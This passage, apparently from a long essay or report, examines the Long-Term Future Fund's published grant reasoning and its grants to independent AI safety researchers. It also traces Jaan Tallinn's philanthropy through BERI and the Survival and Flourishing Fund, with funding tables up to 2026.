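Habryka had himself raised the concern about outreach to minors. He wrote that anyone who tries to change the course of a young person's life must respect their autonomy and avoid social pressure, and he relied on the olympiads' organisers to know how to protect their contestants. In the comments, he said it would be actively wrong to try to persuade high-school students to join the community. Another participant agreed and hoped the winners would learn to think independently, even if they ended up as critics of effective altruism.

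The separation was incomplete, because the plan included a leaflet about SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR. A few months later, in the fund's next report, Zhu described ESPR as a programme that introduces promising high-school students to effective altruism. A teenager who liked the novel and followed the leaflet could reach the movement in two steps. That may be harmless, since the student would choose each step, but the olympiad organisers' approval of a novel as a prize did not settle whether the second step was appropriate.

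### The argument about the comments

The thread grew to more than 180 comments, and some readers began to worry about its effect on the managers. One reader found the report more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report, but feared that because Habryka had written so much, he would have to defend it all against quibbles, uncharitable readings and occasional rudeness, and that future managers would write less as a result. The reader suggested that critics ask only important questions and make them easy to answer.

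Others added that harsh attacks might make it harder to recruit managers and might drive out the existing ones sooner. Applicants might also refuse to let a fund discuss them publicly if strangers were going to ridicule them. That would be a serious loss, because published reasons are one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a fund's managers want.

A prospective applicant took the opposite view, arguing that grantmakers steer the whole movement, so they need all the criticism they can get and should learn to welcome it, even when it is made in bad faith. Someone replied that a post with more than 100 comments had enough criticism, but too little of it was good.

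Habryka was more relaxed than his defenders, and said that people should feel free to report an immediate reaction without turning it into a policy proposal, as long as they presented it as a reaction and not a verdict. Once the discussion had slowed, he was "quite happy" with how people had received the report. At least one sceptic disagreed with some of the grants but thought much better of the fund after reading the reasons for them.

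### What happened to the long explanations

If the criticism had discouraged the managers, the next reports should have been shorter. The table gives the approximate length of four reports, including their introductions.

| Report | Characters | Recipients covered | Characters per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 86,100 | 23 | 3,700 |
| August 2019 | 115,800 | 13 | 8,900 |
| April 2020 | 18,300 | 13 | 1,400 |
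| May 2021 | 106,100 | 27 | 3,900 |

The first report after the argument was more than twice as detailed per recipient. In it, Habryka repeated his promise to give his actual reasons and again recommended the kind of grant that had caused the argument, $20,000 for Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg to write fiction about existential risk. He predicted that many readers would be surprised or confused, and referred them to his case for the olympiad books. This time he also listed what fiction does badly, such as weighing evidence that needs graphs and tables, or defining technical terms precisely.

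His one change was to warn readers, in the August report, not to add up his criticisms and conclude that he thought poorly of the grants. He had doubts about almost every project the fund supported, often because he could imagine a better one that nobody had proposed, but he still thought the round as a whole was very good. Publishing such doubts can easily make a good grant look weaker than one that another manager described in two approving sentences.

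The long explanations stopped with the following round. Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, blamed a lack of time and planned to publish fuller reasons within a few weeks. They had not appeared when he wrote his part of the April 2020 report. He said there that the pandemic had disrupted his plans. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add, for reasons he hoped to explain later. He put the chance of longer explanations for either round at about 40 per cent.

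Hostile comments are not among these reasons. Someone tired of criticism might well call it a loss of excitement, so the fear could be partly right. But Habryka wrote his longest explanations after the worst of the criticism, which counts against it. Lack of time is a better explanation. Habryka was an unpaid volunteer with another job, and the April and August reports had needed Pace as a second drafter and Aaron Gertler as an editor.

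The fund resumed detailed reports later in 2020 and continued them in May 2021, when it had a new chair and more managers to share the writing. In his sections, Adam Gleave paid as much attention as Habryka had to what might go wrong. The detailed reporting was still hard to keep up, and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues acknowledged in *July 2021* that the report was substantially delayed.

By this time the managers were paying more attention to how publicity could harm recipients. In its May 2021 report, EA Funds said that recipients checked what the managers wrote about them before publication. It encouraged people who wanted less detail to apply anyway, and offered to make a grant anonymously or pass the request to a private donor. From July, recipients could decline a public report. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues counted two refusals among 34 recipients in *Long-Term Future Fund December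 2021 grant recommendations*, and the fund sent another two grants, worth $110,000, to private funders. Those numbers suggest that most people who took the fund's money were willing to accept a published account of its reasons, but they leave out anyone who didn't apply because they feared publicity.

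## Independent researchers on small grants

The LTFF's reports are also the best record of what its managers hoped to get from funding individuals. Some grantees worked alone, without an employer or supervisor. Others were students who wanted to spend more time on AI safety than their universities paid for. Their grants usually ranged from $10,000 to $80,000, and the managers often had little evidence to judge them by beyond a few essays, a conversation and a colleague's recommendation.

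### What the money bought

The smallest of these grants paid for a few months of study. In April 2019 Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to learn about AI safety and current machine-learning methods before starting a doctorate. Lummis planned to read standard textbooks, write well-known learning algorithms from scratch and start a public index of AI safety papers. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on that round, Oliver Habryka argued that students benefit from a period of study like this because a conventional academic path could push them straight into making AI more capable. He said this was probably the grant he felt least confident about, and its small size made him comfortable checking it less.

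Vincent Luczkow, a master's student in Montreal, received $10,000 in April 2020 for a project on limiting the side effects of AI systems. Adam Gleave expected him to spend some of it on conferences and use the rest to replace income from a teaching job. Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that stipends at Luczkow's institute were about $18,000 to $21,500 a year, compared with at least $40,000 at a typical American university.

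Full-time researchers needed more, and the amounts rose over time. In August 2019 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 to apply abstract mathematics to AI safety. Alex Zhu expected the money to last about 18 months, which works out to $20,000 a year. Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science, received $60,000 for one year in 2021. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report, its managers commonly offered new recipients about 70 per cent of what they could expect to earn in industry. A guest manager explained that the share would be lower for someone who could earn $300,000, and might be 100 per cent for someone who would otherwise earn $50,000.

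Some of the money went to people changing careers. *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* is a first-hand account by a software engineer with three and a half years of work experience, partly at Amazon. The engineer's only experience of machine learning before applying to the LTFF was half of an online course.

Other grants gave people time between jobs. Tegan McCaslin had left AI Impacts when she received $30,000 in April 2019 to study how AI might develop. Habryka had read only a little of her research and said it was not why he recommended the grant. He argued that low salaries in the field left people with few savings, so a researcher whose job did not work out had to look for income immediately when she should have been building skills and trying out other organisations.

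### Judging people with short records

The managers' best evidence was public writing, because anyone could read it and several people could judge it independently. When an applicant had published little, the managers relied on references. Tushant Jha received $40,000 in 2020 to visit research organisations and move into work on AI safety. Jha had produced hardly any public work, and Habryka based his recommendation mostly on strong references and a few conversations.

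Sometimes the managers relied on another funder's checks. BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute had already investigated one project that requested $27,000, and the applicant needed the money only because of logistical problems with other grantmakers, so Habryka did not assess the request in detail. This saved time on a small grant, but if several funders do the same, all of them can appear to have vetted a project that only one examined closely.

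Gleave also thought that the doctoral students who applied to the LTFF were disproportionately people whom others had rejected, because most of those the fund would want to support could get money from a university, a government or a supervisor. This concerned him less when an applicant had a clear reason for lacking other money. Amon Elders, for example, received $250,000 for a doctorate in Britain because he was ineligible for most other funding, and he had offers from five doctoral programmes.

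### Backing the person or the project

In April 2019 Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student who supported himself by teaching, received $30,000 to spend at least one term on research. Turner wanted to stop AI systems from causing large side effects while they pursue a goal. His method compares how well a system could achieve a range of other goals after taking an action with how well it could achieve them if it did nothing. It penalizes any large difference, which discourages the system from breaking things or acquiring power it does not need.

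Habryka admired the way Turner worked. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, had started on open problems before he finished studying the background, and had asked for criticism early. However, Habryka doubted that Turner's line of research would do much to solve the central problems of AI safety, and various researchers he had spoken to agreed. He recommended the grant because others whose judgement he trusted were enthusiastic. Without their enthusiasm, he would probably have refused it or offered less.

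The LTFF gave Turner another $30,000 in 2021 to continue the work. He later finished his doctorate and joined Google DeepMind. The managers hoped for careers like this, but Turner had collaborated with DeepMind's safety team before the first grant, so he might well have followed the same path without the grants.

John Wentworth's $35,000 grant in 2021 was easier to justify because he had already published many articles on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety. He wanted to test whether AI systems trained on data about the world tend to develop the same broad concepts as people. If they do, it may be much easier to find out which concepts a system is using and to direct it towards human goals. Evan Hubinger found the project exciting, but wrote in EA Funds' May 2021 report that the grant would have been worth making even if he had not. He thought researchers who had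 done good work deserved "a sort of tenure" so that they could follow ideas that others did not yet find promising.

A $35,000 grant pays for a year at most, while tenure normally lasts until retirement. In late 2021 the managers recommended Wentworth for another $50,000 and passed the recommendation to a private funder, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's report that December. But he still depended on a new funding decision each time.

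In 2020, Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, received a $55,000 grant that he could use only to build a benchmark, a standard test of how well language models predict human moral judgements. Much of the money was to pay online workers to write and check questions. Gleave liked Hendrycks's earlier benchmarks, but warned that most benchmarks attract few users and that researchers might mistake a good score for a solution to the problem of teaching AI human values. Hendrycks and his colleagues released a dataset of this kind, ETHICS, later that year. In 2022, he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The dataset is a plausible result of the grant, but a grant restricted to one benchmark can explain little of his later career.

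The Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 in April 2019 to make YouTube videos explaining the technical problems of AI safety. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) found that his videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and that the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Those nine drew roughly 963,000 views in total, at about 4 cents per view if this grant paid for all of them. The fund was evidently satisfied, because it gave Miles another $121,575 in 2023 for a year's salary. But Sempere pointed out that the videos' value depended on whether they produced researchers or donors or changed society more broadly, which view counts don't measure.

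The three $30,000 grants that Zhu recommended in the same round are harder to judge. They went to Anand Srinivasan, David Girardo and Nikhil Kunapuli for what Zhu called "deconfusion" research, which tries to make a vague concept precise enough for others to work with. Kunapuli, for example, looked to biology for ideas about AI safety. He noted that most mutations do not kill the organism or destroy its ecosystem, and hoped that the reasons would help explain how an AI system can explore safely and cope with unfamiliar conditions. Success might amount to a better definition that only a few specialists could recognise, so Zhu wanted MIRI to assess the results. The fund's reports of August 2019, April 2020 and May 2021 do not name any of the three as recipients, but they may not have applied again.

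McCaslin had received two grants by 2021, when she was awarded a third, of $80,401. The first had been a bet on her, because Habryka hardly knew her work. For the third, the managers could judge two substantial pieces of research: a report comparing the brains of birds and primates, and a draft comparing biological evolution with machine learning as ways of producing intelligence. Daniel Eth thought that the questions were important and her methods mostly reasonable, but that both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions.

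### Sempere's count

Sempere also evaluated the other grants from November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after the fund made them. To keep the evaluation quick, Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient, usually without contacting anyone. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23, some of which went to organisations, into five groups.

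| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, but the two successful groups in the table contain 11 of the 23 grants (48 per cent) and about 40 per cent of the money. The rate would still be 48 per cent if every grant with little information had failed, and 74 per cent if all of them had succeeded.

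The last group could contain failures, or good work that is hard to find. Sempere initially took finding nothing as a bad sign, but followed up on some of these grants and found work that was unpublished or that a quick search had missed. A fund that supports private study should expect this, because a person can learn a great deal in six months without producing anything public.

In this table, a grant is a success if it achieved roughly what the managers had wanted, or something similarly valuable, so a modest project that went to plan counts as much as a major discovery. Suppose ten of the 11 successes were worth one unit each and the other was worth 100. If that grant had failed, the success rate would fall from 48 to 43 per cent, but the total value would fall by 91 per cent. EA Funds expects its new fund's returns to be about this uneven, with most early grants yielding little or nothing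 and an occasional great success making up for the rest.

This is why Sempere and one of the first readers could draw different conclusions from the same table. Sempere found the success rate disappointing but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The reader thought that so many good results meant the fund was taking too little. The table cannot show who was right because it does not estimate how much good each grant did.

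Sempere kept all but two of the individual assessments private, because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One of the two published assessments, of a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, relied largely on the organiser's own account of its results. Sempere shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful.

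The managers later told forum readers that they were working on further evaluations, especially of grants for study. They had made some informal internal assessments and believed that these grants often helped people move quickly into useful work, but they had no results ready to publish. They hoped to use outside evaluators to reduce bias. One manager regretted the lack of public follow-up and said it would be a top priority if other duties left more time.

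In the meantime, donors had some outside advice. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund, partly because it had high-quality applicants. The quality of applicants is a good reason to expect useful grants, but it doesn't show what happened to the people who received them.

### Why it is hard to credit a grant

An applicant who impresses a committee is likely to do well even without its money. Since the LTFF's managers were already scoring applications, the fund could have learned more about the effect of its grants by following both the people it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. But the groups would have been small. Suppose 12 of 20 narrowly accepted applicants were still working on AI safety three years later, compared with 8 of 20 who were narrowly rejected. Even if the grants had no effect, a gap at least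 that wide in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the fund would have needed to combine many rounds to learn much.

Sempere found that recipients did much better when they already had experience of the kind of work they proposed. Selecting for experience helps funders choose applicants who will do well, but it also makes the effect of the money harder to see, because these people had shown they would do the work unpaid. It also favours applicants with savings, who can afford to build a record before anyone pays them.

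Most successful people also have several sources of support. Miles received about $12,000 a year from viewers through Patreon, and probably some advertising revenue. If he needed both his viewers' money and the LTFF's to make the videos, each could claim full credit for them, and the credit would be counted twice. Sempere suggested dividing it by Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could have joined. Two equally necessary contributors each get half. Dividing the credit this way raises the LTFF's cost per credited view, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents would be cheap.

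The people best able to evaluate the grants often had ties to the fund. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested Sempere's evaluation, had received $70,000 from the LTFF in April 2019 and was a guest manager in 2021. The fund had also granted Sempere $41,337 for independent research in late 2020. Sempere excluded five grants, which dealt with the most direct conflicts of interest, and the published table is not flattering. But an evaluator who hopes to stay in a small field has reasons to be gentle with its funders and researchers.

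### The case for and against working alone

Gleave set a fairly high bar for long independent projects because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. When Eth recommended McCaslin's third grant, he wrote that a person who works alone can drift away from the questions that matter to the field, get too little criticism to improve, and struggle to find readers even for good work. He thought McCaslin had not drifted, but that her research had received less attention than it deserved. He advised her to publish more unfinished work so that others could respond to it earlier.

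The managers often tried to reduce isolation by choosing people who had someone to talk to. Hubinger gave Shimi about an hour of informal advice a week, and Gietelink Oldenziel was to report regularly to researchers at MIRI. An hour a week is much less than a good employer provides, but it means someone will notice if a project has stalled.

Graduate school offers more supervision, but one commenter argued that a doctorate can also waste talent and make people miserable, and that it lasts five to ten times as long as a typical independent grant. By that reasoning, a cautious funder should be more hesitant about doctoral students than about people trying research for six months. Eth added that many academics would dismiss questions like McCaslin's as too speculative, so some work might not happen at universities. These are good arguments for funding a short trial, but weaker ones for funding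 someone to work alone for many years.

Gleave also had a reason to help existing researchers before adding new ones. He preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work to eleven who each produce one, although the total is the same, because a larger field has to spend more time communicating and its reputation depends partly on the average quality of its members. By this reasoning, a grant that brings in a new independent researcher has to add slightly more work to be as worthwhile as one that makes an existing researcher more productive.

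Short grants also make it hard to plan. For two years the LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months. In that time Smith and several collaborators used a technique called sparse autoencoders to break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The AI company Anthropic later published similar work, which attracted a lot of attention. This is one of the strongest examples in favour of funding independent researchers, but it took repeated grants, and the fund could have stopped after any of them.

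A more serious objection is that people were selected through acquaintance, which affects who gets a chance at all. The Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report includes $23,000 for Stag Lynn, who was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him, and $20,000 for a friend of Zhu's from university. Zhu disclosed both ties and published a second opinion on Lynn from Habryka. In the previous round, Habryka had recommended $20,000 for his housemate Connor Flexman. He admitted that he had seen no concrete, externally checkable evidence that clearly demonstrated Flexman's judgement and competence. The interim policy that EA Funds later adopted would have required Habryka to recuse himself by default.

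Habryka's defence, set out in McCaslin's case, was that it takes less to find a new role for someone who has already earned the community's trust than to start with a stranger. An equally able outsider might need several years to understand the field and prove reliable. That may be true, but it also means that outsiders need the fund's help more. Sempere's results support choosing people with a record of doing the work, which is different from choosing people a manager knows. The managers did sometimes take a chance on strangers. In 2021 they gave $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who was almost unknown to them, to study how altruism evolved. Hubinger had spoken to him and liked the idea, and the small sum limited the loss if they were wrong.

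### Whether it leads to a career

The nearest figures on careers come from MATS, the mentoring programme that BERI once housed. MATS followed up 36 scholars who had stayed on for an extension in 2024. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some related work. A third were independent researchers, 22 per cent were taking doctorates and only 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 17 per cent had not yet found employment. These scholars had been selected and mentored, so people who studied alone on an LTFF grant may well have fared worse. The large share of independent researchers suggests that even a good programme can leave people needing another grant.

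MATS also surveyed its former scholars in 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful and engaged people were more likely to answer, and that their views on how much MATS had helped them were subjective. A survey of the LTFF's recipients would have the same response bias unless it traced the people who did not reply.

In August 2026, EA Funds argued that the field now had plenty of fellowships, courses and study grants to develop people, but too few organisations that could employ them. Its Transformative AI Fund still accepts applications from individuals, though it puts more emphasis on helping them start organisations.

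## Jaan Tallinn's giving, from BERI's grants programme to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Some of the LTFF's money for independent researchers came from Jaan Tallinn. In its two 2021 rounds, SFF awarded the LTFF about $2.1 million from him, more than the LTFF had granted in all of 2019 or all of 2020. After Skype, Tallinn invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. He also helped found two of his grantees, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

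Tallinn relied mostly on people who already worked in the field to find and judge grants for him, first through BERI and then through SFF. Unlike Moskovitz and Tuna, he did not set up a large foundation with its own grantmaking staff.

### BERI's grants programme

BERI announced its grants programme in September 2017, seven months after its incorporation, with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn's donation of about $5 million followed in December. By the end of March 2018 the programme had made these grants, according to Timelines Wiki:

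| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | General support, mostly towards a permanent venue | $900,000 |
| CFAR | The discussion site LessWrong | $100,000 |
| MIRI | General support | $200,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | General support | $150,000 |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | A conference and a symposium | $25,000 |

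CFAR received 73 per cent of this money. One grant of $800,000, to help it buy the venue, was almost as large as the LTFF's entire April 2019 round, which went to 21 recipients. Andrew Critch, who ran BERI and played a central part in making grants from Tallinn's donations, had co-founded CFAR. His position resembled that of the LTFF managers who recommended grants to former colleagues, but the sums were much larger and the donor could question him directly. In January 2018 BERI incorporated a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, to add oversight of its grantmaking.

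BERI also opened an experimental programme of computing grants in December 2017. In autumn 2018 it held a grant competition for individuals, which Tallinn also funded.

### The hand-off and the three similar names

In 2019 BERI announced that it would stop distributing Tallinn's money to other charities. One or more separate teams would take over, and Critch would oversee the transfer and probably keep advising Tallinn. BERI continued making grants to individuals as part of its university collaborations. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to pay for another open competition.

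The separation helped BERI, whose main work was supporting university groups. A charity that gets most of its income from one person can lose its public charity status, because the tax authority counts only a small part of that person's gifts as public support. Once BERI no longer distributed Tallinn's money, it could also apply for it as other organisations did. In 2021 its collaborations with university groups received about $1.4 million through SFF.

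BERI's programme for grants to organisations gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2019. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide where to give. It has a donor-advised fund under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses others. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped to design its S-process, which turns several people's numerical judgements into grant amounts.

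Two other bodies have names similar to SFF's. Survival and Flourishing .Org (SAF), a sister project, appears in SFF's list of grants only once, as the source of $218,000 for a research scholars' programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in late 2020. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company formerly called Survival and Flourishing .Com, develops the software for the S-process, helps run the rounds and pays some of the grants. Ethan Ashkie joined SFC as a product manager in 2023 and became chief executive later that year.

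SFC can pay individuals directly, which a donor-advised fund cannot do. SFF told applicants from the start that they needed to be a charity or have one as a sponsor. In 2020, for instance, Tallinn paid $30,000 through Johns Hopkins University so that Milan Griffes could take a master's degree in mental health. In 2024, SFC handled an unconditional gift of $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Six rounds in three years

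SFF's published round totals start in the last quarter of 2019, but its list of grants includes an earlier round of $880,000, which brings the 2019 total to about $2.9 million. The table uses the individual grants to divide each round by donor.

| Round | Tallinn | SFF's account and SAF | Other donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | – | $0.88 million | – | $0.88 million |
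| Fourth quarter of 2019 | $1.09 million | $0.92 million | – | $2.01 million |
| First half of 2020 | $0.92 million | $0.65 million | $0.25 million | $1.82 million |
| Second half of 2020 | $2.71 million | $0.65 million | $0.25 million | $3.61 million |
| First half of 2021 | $9.51 million | – | $0.24 million | $9.76 million |
| Second half of 2021 | $8.86 million | – | $0.75 million | $9.61 million |

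For the second half of 2020, SFF announced a total of $3.625 million, about $20,000 more than the grants on its list.

SFF's own account started with money that Tallinn had given to BERI, so his share in the early rounds was larger than the first column shows. The account had paid out about $2.9 million by the end of 2020, more than its starting grant, so it must have received further donations. It made no grants in the 2021 rounds, when Tallinn supplied 95 per cent of the money under his own name.

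The other donors were Jed McCaleb, who helped create the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, and the Casey and Family Foundation, which had given BERI $100,000 in 2017. The foundation joined in the second half of 2021 and made one grant of $500,000. These donors diversified SFF's funding a little, but it would have been a very small fund without Tallinn.

SFF used six recommenders, the people who judge each round, in late 2019 and six in each round of 2021, but the sum distributed per recommender rose from about $335,000 to $1.6 million. The average recipient got about $100,000 in late 2019 and about $565,000 two years later, which was more than 13 times the LTFF's average grant. SFF could therefore support whole organisations for a year or more, whereas the LTFF mostly funded individuals or small projects.

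The totals for some rounds may leave out related grants. Until the first half of 2021, any recommender could veto SFF's official endorsement of a grant. A donor could still fund the project, but it would not appear on the list.

### From AI safety to meditation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) shows that the early money went to a wide range of causes. The largest recipient, at $300,000 or 15 per cent of the round, was the Longevity Research Institute, which studied ways to extend healthy life. A meditation project called Optimizing Awakening and Kindness received $100,000. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws, received $60,000, and the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for legal rights for nature, received $30,000.

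Only about a quarter of that round went to groups that clearly worked on AI, such as AI Impacts and Ought. The share is higher if one includes organisations like CFAR and 80,000 Hours, which worked on several causes but sent many people into AI safety. Even then, the round covered a broader range of subjects than most LTFF rounds.

A reader later asked Tallinn whether he had lost interest in longevity, since the institute no longer appeared in SFF's lists. Tallinn (2021), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, replied that he had always ranked extending human life below extending the life of civilisation, but thought both very important and was happy to fund both because they competed little for talent. He believed the institute had not applied again. A list of grants is therefore an imperfect guide to a donor's priorities, because it depends on who applied as well as on what the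 donor and recommenders wanted.

ALLFED, the food-resilience group that Adam Gleave had supported with his lottery winnings, grew partly through this money. SFF awarded it $140,000 in the late-2019 round and $1,154,000 across the two 2021 rounds. Lottery winners hoped to start this sort of growth, although Gleave's grant may have had little to do with SFF's later decisions.

In 2021 much more of the money went to a few large recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists four grants of $1 million or more:

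- $1,207,000 for CFAR
- $1,055,000 for LessWrong
- $1,013,000 for Alpenglow, a British policy group on extreme risks that later became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- $1,000,000 for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge

Krueger's group owed $120,000 of this grant to the LTFF under their earlier arrangement. The same round included $388,000 for Expii, a website that teaches mathematics and science, and $291,000 for Generation Pledge, which encourages heirs to large fortunes to give money away.

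The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,417,000 for the LTFF as its largest recommendation, followed by $1,218,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, and $979,000 for ALLFED. Smaller recommendations include $115,000 for a programme of small grants in India and $103,000 for the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people's bodies after death in the hope of reviving them.

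Tallinn was thus funding other grantmakers as well as projects. The LTFF got $675,000 in the first round, less than it had asked for, and more than twice as much in the second. Because its managers then chose the recipients, Tallinn's money could reach individuals and small projects that SFF's own rounds did not cover. The arrangement also made the LTFF less independent, because its other large funder was Open Philanthropy and so it relied heavily on the same two funders as much of the field.

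SFF's recommenders and advisers also had ties to some recipients. Critch received $898,000 for his research at Berkeley in the first round of 2021. Katja Grace, a recommender in that round, led AI Impacts, which received $303,000. Oliver Habryka, a recommender in both rounds that year, ran LessWrong. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, received about $640,000 through SFF in 2019 and 2020, nearly all of it from him or from SFF's account. Outsiders competing for the same money had reason to want a clear account of how SFF handled these ties, although Tallinn was free to support his own institute and could hardly find experienced advisers in such a small field who had no connection to any applicant.

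### A pledge tied to the price of ether

In 2020 Tallinn publicly pledged to give a minimum amount each year until 2024. His short post announcing this, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), linked to a page with the terms and his policies on giving. He later calculated the minimum as 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Only "endpoint grants" count towards it, his term for money that an organisation spends on its own work rather than passing on as further grants.

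In 2021 ether was cheapest at $718.11, so the calculation was:

20,000 × $718.11 = $14,362,200

Tallinn (2022) reported $22 million in endpoint grants for that year, $7.6 million above the minimum. The total included $1.9 million for organisations that make grants themselves, among them the LTFF, and he acknowledged that some of this probably should not count. Excluding all of it would still leave about $20.1 million.

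| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum | Endpoint grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About $2 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

Using the lowest price protected Tallinn from a promise he might struggle to keep. Ether traded above $4,000 later in 2021, and at that price a pledge of the same 20,000 coins would have committed him to giving more than $80 million. If the price had then collapsed before he sold any, he might have had to give away several times as many coins to meet the pledge.

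The formula was less helpful to grantees, because the minimum depended on ether's lowest price of the year, which nobody could know until the year ended. A charity could be confident that Tallinn would keep giving, but could not calculate a guaranteed budget for the field in advance. The minimum also rose about twentyfold between 2020 and 2024 because ether became more valuable, whether or not the number of good projects had grown as fast. Tallinn gave well above the minimum in all three years shown, so his own decisions mattered more than the formula.

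The pledge also showed that, for a time, Tallinn had more money available than SFF could evaluate. In his report on 2021, he mentioned a large charitable project outside that year's figures and wrote that the S-process alone could not handle such an amount if the price of ether held up.

### New ways to give, and more applicants

One response was to give more people money to distribute. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote on his blog that Tallinn had invited him and others to award grants through a new SFF programme. Aaronson got $200,000 for charities of his choice, preferably ones with some bearing on the survival and flourishing of the planet and civilisation. He hoped his post would also bring SFF new applicants. These speculation grants can reach an organisation within about a month, whereas a full round takes six to eight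 months. They have since become the usual way into a round, and more than 95 per cent of applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one.

In 2024 SFF added an Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients without waiting for applications. Its listed grants for that year total about $16.6 million, compared with $19.9 million from the main application round. The largest was $4 million to Mila, the Montreal machine-learning institute, for work on safe AI. The Signal Foundation, which supports the encrypted messaging service, received $1 million. Such a committee can act quickly and approach people who would never apply, but applicants cannot compete for the money it gives out.

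The totals of the S-process rounds since 2021 were:

| Year | Total | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Includes $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | Includes $4.1 million for hardware that could enforce limits on the use of AI chips |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | One round with three groups of recommenders |
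| 2026 | $63.6 million | Main round only |

Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had spent $2 million on administration and software for philanthropy in 2024, on top of his $51 million in grants. His five-year pledge had ended, but he had already given more than $4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million for that year's SFF round. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending his fortune before advanced AI arrived, he said that he did not, that his forecasts were very uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, he would not know how best to spend it.

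By then the shortage had reversed. Tallinn wrote that SFF's money was getting "ridiculously contested", and he introduced matching pledges to push applicants to raise money elsewhere. An organisation that accepts such a pledge gets the money only if other donors contribute, at a rate set in advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, 28 per cent of the amount recommended. Of the $1.6 million recommended for MIRI, $1.4 million depended on outside gifts. Matching may make charities less dependent on Tallinn, but it favours those that already have other supporters or staff who can raise money.

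The money had also become more concentrated on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) put AI's share of the 2025 recommendations at 86 per cent and biosecurity's at 7 per cent. The increase in AI's share since late 2019 is too large to be explained by reasonable disagreement about which organisations count as AI groups. It probably reflects both the rapid progress of AI and Tallinn's stated priorities. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, these include legal liability for AI developers, speed limits, certificates for data centres, off-switches, and useful applications such as AI for healthcare.

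### The 2026 round and its second donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round and expected to announce the results in September. SFF now puts the total at $63.64 million, more than twice the top of that range, mainly because Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor. The published list shows about $29 million from Moskovitz and $25 million from Tallinn, plus $9 million in matching pledges from Tallinn. Without Moskovitz's money, the round would have exceeded the top of the range by about $6 million.

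Tallinn and Moskovitz divided their money differently. ALLFED received $562,000 from Moskovitz but only $19,000 from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of $92,000. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, received $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. In 2021, an organisation that Open Philanthropy turned down could hope for a different decision from SFF, which had separate donors and evaluators. SFF still has its own evaluators, but nearly half the money in its main round now comes from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

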